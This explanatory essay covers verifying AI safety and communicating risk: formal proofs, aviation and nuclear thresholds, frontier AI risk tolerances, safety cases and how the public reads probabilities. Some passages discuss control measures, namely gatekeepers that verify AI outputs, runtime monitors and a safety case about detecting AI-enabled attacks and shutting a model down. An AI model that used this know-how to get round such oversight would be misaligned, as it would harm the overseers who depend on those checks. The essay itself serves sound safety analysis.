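The main objection is that a proof covers only what somebody specified and modelled. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, whose software was guaranteed to run as designed. That did not guarantee a safe landing on Mars. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, since its makers must still convince everyone that it matches reality, and that they could spend that effort working out directly what might go wrong.

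Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a drug pump chooses a dose every five minutes and ε is 1 in 10,000. The probability that the proof holds is then at least 97% for one day, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 42% for 30 days.

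*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. It adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

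This is a good answer for the insulin pump, because doctors know roughly how fast insulin can act and a sensor would soon reveal a wrong prediction. It is much less convincing for the chatbot, because a world model that covered everything patients might do with an answer would include some disasters, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. An assumption can also be wrong even when it is stated, though stating it makes the mistake easier to find.

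Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since scaled back its hopes for the idea. It had wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which would verify its outputs before they took effect. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the agency's programme, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for proofs, and is starting with cybersecurity, which is sensible because a world model of a computer is much easier to write than one of a patient.

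### What AI-written proofs have changed

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. Either amount is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can check the proofs automatically. Claude also worked on the compiled code that computers run. Keles explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code and often has bugs.

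Independently checking a huge proof can still be difficult. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written for the proof checker Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 500 gigabytes.

AI has done less to ensure that people prove the right thing. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks correct, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. Sosso,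 Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark for writing verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

A correct proof can also accompany a claim it doesn't support. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent mathematics papers, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary mathematical language. A theorem can be true and proved in Lean even if the written argument for it has a gap. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), the same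 mismatch would mean the computer had checked something other than the explanation given to the regulator.

The 123 libraries are also ordinary software, not language models. The maker of the medical chatbot could now verify its dose calculator much more cheaply. But the proof would not show that the language model gives the calculator the right patient's weight.

### Describing a proof accurately

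Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the proved properties and everything the proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation does this in its review of proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. The review lists ordinary assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean, and unusual ones, such as the consistency of the system's memory. Ammann adds that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are considering and not another.

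A public statement therefore has to identify the exact system, the property, the range of inputs, the assumptions and the most important things the proof leaves out. If the proof depends on sampling, as in randomized smoothing, the statement also has to give the probability that the certificate is false. For the financial adviser, an accurate statement might be: "We have proved that version 4 of our portfolio program, as it runs on our servers, puts at most 30% in shares for every client who scores 3 or less on our risk questionnaire and invests for up to 40 years. The proof assumes that the proof checker and our description of the computer's arithmetic are correct. We have not proved that the questionnaire measures risk tolerance well or that the portfolio won't lose money."

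## Turning a probability into a pass or a fail

Even if a verifier proves that an insulin pump keeps the daily risk of dangerously low blood sugar below one in a million, somebody has to decide whether that is low enough. Aircraft regulators have made this kind of decision since the 1960s. They use a probability to decide whether to certify an aircraft, and passengers learn only that it was certified.

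### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't certify a large airliner unless every catastrophic failure of its systems is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA guide for manufacturers, defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA allows less severe failures to be more likely.

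| Failure | Typical effect on the people on board | Highest allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

British regulators arrived at the one in a billion while certifying Concorde and writing the rules that followed. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Checking the total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

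(1/1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose an airliner model flies 50 million hours before the last one retires. A failure exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of ever happening, which fits the FAA's description of "extremely improbable" as something nobody expects in the lifetime of the fleet. But 100 types of failure, each at the limit, would together cause about five accidents, so the risk of a crash can be much higher than one in a billion per hour. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

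Engineers calculate the figure from the reliability of the parts, because confirming it by flying would take too long. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without the failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in the same hour, the chance of losing both in any given hour is one in a billion. But if one in 100 of the main computer's failures comes from a fire or a software bug that also disables the backup, the chance is at least one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

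The FAA doesn't accept the calculation alone, partly for this reason. With narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The manufacturer has to justify its assumptions and data, and engineers have to judge whether the result is believable.

### What the verdict leaves out

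The FAA lets manufacturers treat anything up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, and sometimes allows more. Imagine three designs whose calculated risks of the same catastrophic failure are 3.1 in a billion, 2.9 in a billion and 2.9 in a trillion. If the FAA applied the usual allowance strictly and everything else were equal, it would reject the first and approve the other two. The first design is almost as safe as the second, and the difference between them is probably smaller than the error in either calculation. The calculated risks of the two approved designs differ by a factor of a thousand, but passengers would hear only that both are certified.

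A passenger deciding whether to board loses little by this, since both risks are tiny. But the manufacturer gets no credit for the much safer design and may prefer to save the money.

British nuclear regulation uses two thresholds, which keeps more of the information than a single one would. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how well established safety methods fit advanced AI, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, for example at 1 in 20,000, a plant may run, but its operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep looking for improvements.

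### Risk tolerances for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers usually instead set capability thresholds, which depend only on what a model can do. The likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what other obstacles they face. Capability can be hard to determine too, as Anthropic found when it could no longer confidently say whether its models had some dangerous abilities.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the harm. The developer would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer could describe a scenario and give only the probability as a number, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

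The developer would then translate the tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for capabilities and one for safeguards. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of protection against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Once a developer has set the tolerance, each level of capability requires a minimum level of protection. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of causing the damage in a year, and a model would have a 10% chance if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must remove 90% of that risk. For a stronger model with a 40% chance, they must remove 97.5%. If the best available safeguards remove only 95%, the stronger model's risk is 2% and the developer is over its limit. Campos and colleagues propose that it then stop development until the safeguards improve.

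They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, which has a practical benefit besides legitimacy. If ten companies each allow themselves a 1% chance per year of causing the damage, the chance that at least one causes it in a given year is nearly 10%. Somebody has to divide up the total acceptable risk, as British regulators did for Concorde.

The weakest step is converting a test score into a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might say, for example, which tasks a model would have to perform before a criminal gang's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. Their answers would be degrees of belief, because there is no record of such cases to count. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks remains challenging.

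The score is also uncertain. On a test of 40 tasks, a model that solves 60% of such tasks on average will often score between 50% and 70%, so it may stay under the threshold by luck. A developer can allow for this by acting at a lower score, but it will then sometimes add safeguards too early.

### How company frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had published anything like this. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

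Several of the 12 companies had described the severity of the harm they wanted to prevent, but none stated what probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A reader of OpenAI's framework can't tell whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm, or only one with a 1 in a million chance.

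Both this study and Campos and colleagues' proposal come from the organisation SaferAI, and the study's criteria are derived from the proposal, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's preferred method. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company might be more careful in practice than its score suggests. A company might also score well despite setting a recklessly high risk tolerance. The study covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, but the version that replaced it doesn't require a numerical probability either.

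The study also found companies judging their own risk against their competitors'. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk rivals' models already pose. European transport regulators also use a relative standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That is reasonable where long accident records show how safe the existing systems are. But nobody has a comparable record for a rival's AI model, and small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, ten increases bring the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level.

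An absolute number makes this kind of drift easier to see. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI dangerously speeding up AI research. The revision refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. The company may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders can't check whether progress fits the new wording, as they could have with a doubling.

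### Confidence in a safety case

To show that a system is below a threshold, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that usually ends in a yes-or-no claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to examine how confident a reader should be in such a claim.

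Under Assurance 2.0, the developer first connects the evidence to the claim through explicit logical steps. Staff and outside reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. The main claim counts as unsupported, and no one calculates a probability, until they have answered every defeater or accepted the remaining doubt as tolerable.

Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This allowed one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to update the safety case, and one to shut the model down. One defeater was evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure.

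This small piece of argument has seven parts that could be wrong. Three are the judgements that the evidence supports each stage, three are assumptions behind that evidence, and one is the assumption that no time passes between stages. If the parts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, the whole is right with probability p⁷. For 95% confidence in the whole,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

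The developer would need to be 99.3% sure of every part. With the lower figures that Barrett and colleagues made up for illustration, such as 60% for the evidence about monitoring, confidence in the whole was only 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and doesn't require the parts to be independent, put it at zero.

A complete safety case is much longer. With 70 parts at 99.3% each, confidence would fall to about 60%. A developer who states every assumption gets a lower figure than one who states only half of them, which gives developers an odd incentive to leave assumptions out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the result for a more thorough argument, but the size of the increase is a matter of opinion. A better remedy, where available, is a second, independent argument for the same claim. If each argument has an 80% chance of being sound, the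 chance that at least one is sound is 96%.

Someone also has to estimate the individual probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models instead of human experts, so that outsiders can repeat the estimates. Repeating them would show whether the figures are stable, but models trained on similar text could agree on a wrong answer.

The 95% here measures how far to trust the safety case's conclusion, not the chance that the AI system is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the record of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun. The levels of assurance proposed for audits measure trust in a conclusion too. A developer can often raise confidence in a safety case by claiming less. For example, "the system poses no cyber risk" is hard to defend, but "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1% a year" may be easier.

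### When a reassuring argument is wrong

Readers need to combine the two probabilities, because a very low risk estimate is worth little if the argument for it could easily be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula, which also underlies the earlier example about Anthropic's rating. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

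P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. A reader finds the argument convincing but sees a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the reader would put the risk at 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more work within the same argument and lowered its estimate to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would bring it down to about 1 in 4,000. Money spent on finding mistakes would therefore reduce the reader's estimate far more than money spent on a more impressive figure, provided the checks found nothing seriously wrong.

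A 5% chance of a flaw may be reasonable even for a careful team, because mistakes are common even where people have strong reasons to avoid them. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospitals that imply dose errors in 1–2% of drugs given, and a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They recommend looking for flaws separately in the background theory, the model of the particular situation and the calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another required metric ones, an error that checking the physics would not have revealed.

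One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen with ordinary probabilities. But an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so nothing could pass under this method. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 40,000.

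The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. In the journal version, Ord and colleagues (2010) conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates. This doesn't prove that the collider was dangerous, because the official estimates were close to zero and a much larger risk could still be very small.

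The FAA's ban on catastrophic single faults partly protects against the same problem, because it applies even when a manufacturer has calculated that the fault will almost never happen. The agency also has decades of service experience that could show whether its methods are failing. Frontier developers have no such record for global catastrophes, so they have less reason to think a hidden flaw would have shown up by now.

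### The dispute over numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse the developers of ignoring this kind of doubt. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the essay gives their own views. They reviewed frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after safeguards, or set up a process for estimating probabilities.

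Their most telling evidence is the wording of the frameworks, which leaves out doubt. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that a set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", and "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's description of safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm". The change matters because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can easily miss one that a determined user would bring out later. A framework that treats test results as the model's true limits includes no plan for cases in which the tests are wrong.

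They also object to how companies handle poorly understood dangers. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They argue that companies should raise their estimate of a risk they understand poorly, not leave it off the list. They want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn, largely so that critics can dispute the numbers.

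They suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would scare off investors and alarm politicians. That may be true of some companies, but people without that motive dislike the numbers too. Barrett and colleagues report a study in which 13 of the 19 people interviewed, all of whom work with safety cases, had a negative view of calculating confidence and only one had a positive view. Many doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single trustworthy figure. An earlier review had found that some of the methods produce implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values from their own method mean little.

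They recommend using the values for comparison. In the cyberattack example, the monitoring evidence had the lowest figure, 60%, so better monitoring is the obvious place to start. Raising that figure to 90% would lift overall confidence from about 20% to 30%. Readers can see that this improvement is worth making even if they don't trust the 30% itself.

A pass-or-fail decision is harder, because it depends on the absolute value. Suppose the risk threshold is 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, the reader might think that the chance of a flaw is between 1% and 20%, and that the risk given a flaw is between 0.1% and 10%. The total risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 50. The single figure of 1 in 2,000 passes, but it doesn't show that the reader is unsure whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

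Publishing the range would answer much of the complaint about false precision, though critics could still dispute the assumptions at either end. The regulator would also have to decide in advance how to treat a range that crosses the limit. If the whole range must be below 1 in 1,000, this system fails until the developer finds better evidence, but if only the best estimate must be below that limit, it passes today.

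## How people read probabilities of harm

A developer that publishes a range of possible risks instead of a single figure may fear that the public will trust it less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments used ordinary statistics, not claims about AI.

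In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw the number with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Both additions made the number seem less certain. The vague statement also cut average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, trust was 4.31, not a statistically significant drop.

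The researchers then pooled the four laboratory experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

| Addition to the number | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If one person reads the plain number and another reads it with the vague sentence, the second will trust the number less about 65% of the time. If the second person sees a range instead of the vague sentence, the figure is about 54%. A figure of 50% would mean no effect.

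The BBC experiment ran in a live article about jobs on 15 October 2019. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The word "estimated" made no clear difference here, and in the laboratory people didn't notice any uncertainty when that word was the only sign of it. Readers would probably think "an estimated 0.1% failure rate" is as certain as "a 0.1% failure rate".

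These results are encouraging for honest developers, but when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. Giving a range may reduce trust only a little partly because readers don't take in how wide it is. That would be a problem for a risk estimated at somewhere between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 50. Readers may also be less forgiving of uncertainty from a company that rates its own product than from government statisticians. Unlike people in an experiment on vaccines, none of the participants later saw the figure turn out badly.

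Uncertain statements also spread less, at least when the uncertainty is in words. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used software to score the uncertainty of the wording in about 2.2 million tweets on scientific findings. Among tweets by the same user, those that sounded one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. The researchers also had ChatGPT write a confident and a hesitant version of ten tweets and showed them to 292 people, who trusted the hesitant versions less and were less willing to share them. One original tweet said that a probiotic "may" help the body absorb amino acids, while the confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" it, so people preferred to share a claim that overstated the science. If news about AI safety spreads in the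 same way, a claim that a system is "certified safe" will reach more people than a careful description of its risk.

### Words in place of numbers

Many readers get a probability only in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, officially defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people from a university community in Illinois what probability they thought the IPCC meant in 13 sentences. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%.

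Low probabilities matter more for safety claims, and people read them less accurately. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the researchers put the official range, or a narrower range within it, beside the words, the medians fell to 24% and 17%. The share of estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%. Giving people the definitions in a separate table helped only slightly.

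Some of this confusion may come from how the sentences were worded. The researchers reversed some of the IPCC's statements to get enough examples of "unlikely", so people read, for instance, that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the second negative would have given a high number.

The problem extends beyond Illinois. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of people read the words as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% with numbers alongside. David Budescu, the lead author, suggested to them that people may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their reading, which numbers can't prevent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu,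 2016) reports that redefining the words to match ordinary usage worked about as well as adding numbers, raising agreement in Britain and Australia from 26% to around 40%.

In all the samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated low risks. A developer that writes "very low" to reassure people might alarm some of them. If the developer means 1 in 10,000 and a reader guesses 1%, the reader's figure is 100 times too high. These experiments didn't test "low" and "very low". But if people confuse those terms as they confused "unlikely" and "very unlikely", they learned very little from Anthropic's change from one to the other in August.

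Specialists disagree about words like "likely" even within their own field. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One considered an avalanche "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would produce one. That reading is understandable, because an 8% chance of an avalanche is high for anyone about to ski down the slope.

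The kind of harm also affects how people interpret words for probability. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment in which people gave different numbers for a doctor's "slight chance" depending on whether the condition was warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. A company that uses "low" for the risk of both rude answers and global catastrophes can't assume that readers will take it to mean the same probability in both cases.

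Official definitions differ as well. American intelligence guidelines, which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities*, define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares other scales, in which "likely" can mean up to 100% for the IPCC but only up to 90% for NATO.

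### One risk in two formats

Numbers leave less room for interpretation, but the same risk can still look large or small. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) describes the risk of commercial flying as a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. The two figures agree if passengers make 4.5 billion journeys a year:

4,500,000,000 × 1/30,000,000 = 150

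If 150 out of 4.5 billion airline passengers die, the average passenger's chance of dying is 1 in 30 million. Most people would ignore that chance, but 150 deaths sounds like a disaster. Readers who react to the 150 without asking how many people flew are neglecting the denominator. In an experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high.

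Both formats are useful, but a reader who sees only one depends on whoever chose it. The maker of the medical chatbot would rather advertise 1 dangerous answer in 100,000, while the chatbot's critics would cite 100 a day.

Noetel also compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The comparison is based on forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. It makes the expected harm easy to picture, but it also makes a small chance of one enormous disaster seem like a certain, steady loss of life.

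### Why "almost no risk" is worth so much less

People value the difference between a small risk and none far more than an equal difference between two larger risks. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the underlying pattern, which they called the certainty effect, in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the certain money. They then divided both probabilities by four, which left a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Now 65% of people preferred the chance of 4,000, even though the ratio between the probabilities was the same, because neither option was certain any more.

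In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) measured how much insurance buyers value certainty. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover, but only $500 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire.

By expected value, a policy that pays 99% of the time is worth 99% as much as one that always pays, so the price should fall by just $7, to $693. The students wanted $200 off, and other groups also wanted large discounts.

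| People asked | What they insured | Price of certain cover | Most they would pay with a 1% chance of non-payment | Price suggested by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | House worth $125,000 | $700 | $500 | $693 |
| The same students | House worth $250,000 | $1,300 | $900 | $1,287 |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | $99 |
| 75 money managers | Foreign investment | $1,000 | $750 | $990 |

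Ordinary caution about large losses can't explain this. Wakker and colleagues calculated that a typically cautious buyer of the first policy would want only about half a cent more than the $7. Their explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight. Call the chance of a fire p, the chance of non-payment after a fire r, the loss Z, and the weight that people give to a probability w. If money matters in proportion to its amount, certain cover is worth w(p)Z. The doubtful policy still leaves a chance pr of an unpaid fire, so it is worth

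[w(p) − w(pr)]Z

Dividing the second price by the first gives

1 − w(pr)/w(p) = 500/700 ≈ 0.71

so w(pr) is about 29% of w(p). The students treated an unpaid fire as if it mattered 29% as much as the original danger of a fire, although it was only 1% as likely.

These purchases were imaginary, and people might choose differently with their own money. Wakker and colleagues point out that nearly all real insurance is probabilistic, since policies exclude events such as wars and insurers can go bankrupt. People buy it anyway, probably because nobody draws their attention to a percentage. A company that publishes its failure rate could therefore lose customers to a rival that has the same rate but says only "safe".

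People are especially wary when a product that is supposed to protect them might harm them. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) describe an experiment on vaccines by Koehler and Gershoff. People preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The vaccine they preferred was the more dangerous one, unless the harm was about 100 times worse than having no protection.

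### How safe a driverless car has to be

Researchers have asked how much risk people would accept from driverless cars more often than from any other AI system. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018) describes a survey by Liu, an engineer at Tianjin University, and colleagues. People wanted driverless cars to be about four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. According to ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride*, the result surprised Liu because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough.

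Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with 4,566 people to find out why people demand such a high level of safety from driverless cars. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average human driver. One reason is that most people think they are much better drivers than average. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Participants couldn't rate themselves as worse than average on this scale, so the second study asked people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

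The third study tested whether people would demand less safety if they rated their own driving lower. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, which lowered their average ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. These participants then demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands of driverless cars did not clearly change. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver, so many of them held the machine to a higher standard.

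Even a stated improvement can be hard to understand. In the second study, respondents read that a "10% safer" car would change a lifetime risk of death from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660, whereas a 10% reduction gives 1 in 667. The error is small, but if specialists can make it, passengers probably can't be expected to work out the risk themselves.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites evidence that pedestrians and cyclists view driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers do. A plausible reason is that their safety depends on how other people drive. The paper adds that researchers usually ask people how dangerous they find driverless cars, but seldom ask the same about human drivers.

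Demanding a very high level of safety can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But the estimate depends on people using the cars, and most participants said they wouldn't.

Waymo's robotaxis may already be as safe as the public asked them to be. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which they had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. By that measure they are more than five times as safe, although Liu's survey concerned deaths. The reduction in crashes of all kinds varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, where differences in what counts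 as a reportable crash may have affected the result.

AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, based on a 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation, found that 74% of US drivers had heard of robotaxis and 53% would not choose to ride in one. This suggests that a good safety record won't persuade people by itself, although many of those unwilling to ride may never have seen the crash figures and might accept a car they knew to be five times as safe.

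### Accuracy and catastrophe

For other AI systems, people can compare a stated accuracy with their own experience. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants estimated a system's accuracy after each of three rounds of a task. Their estimates changed from round to round, although the round explained only about 2% of the variation. A hospital's staff will form their own view of a chatbot within a few weeks, regardless of its stated accuracy. That view is almost useless for judging rare dangerous errors, because most staff will never see one.

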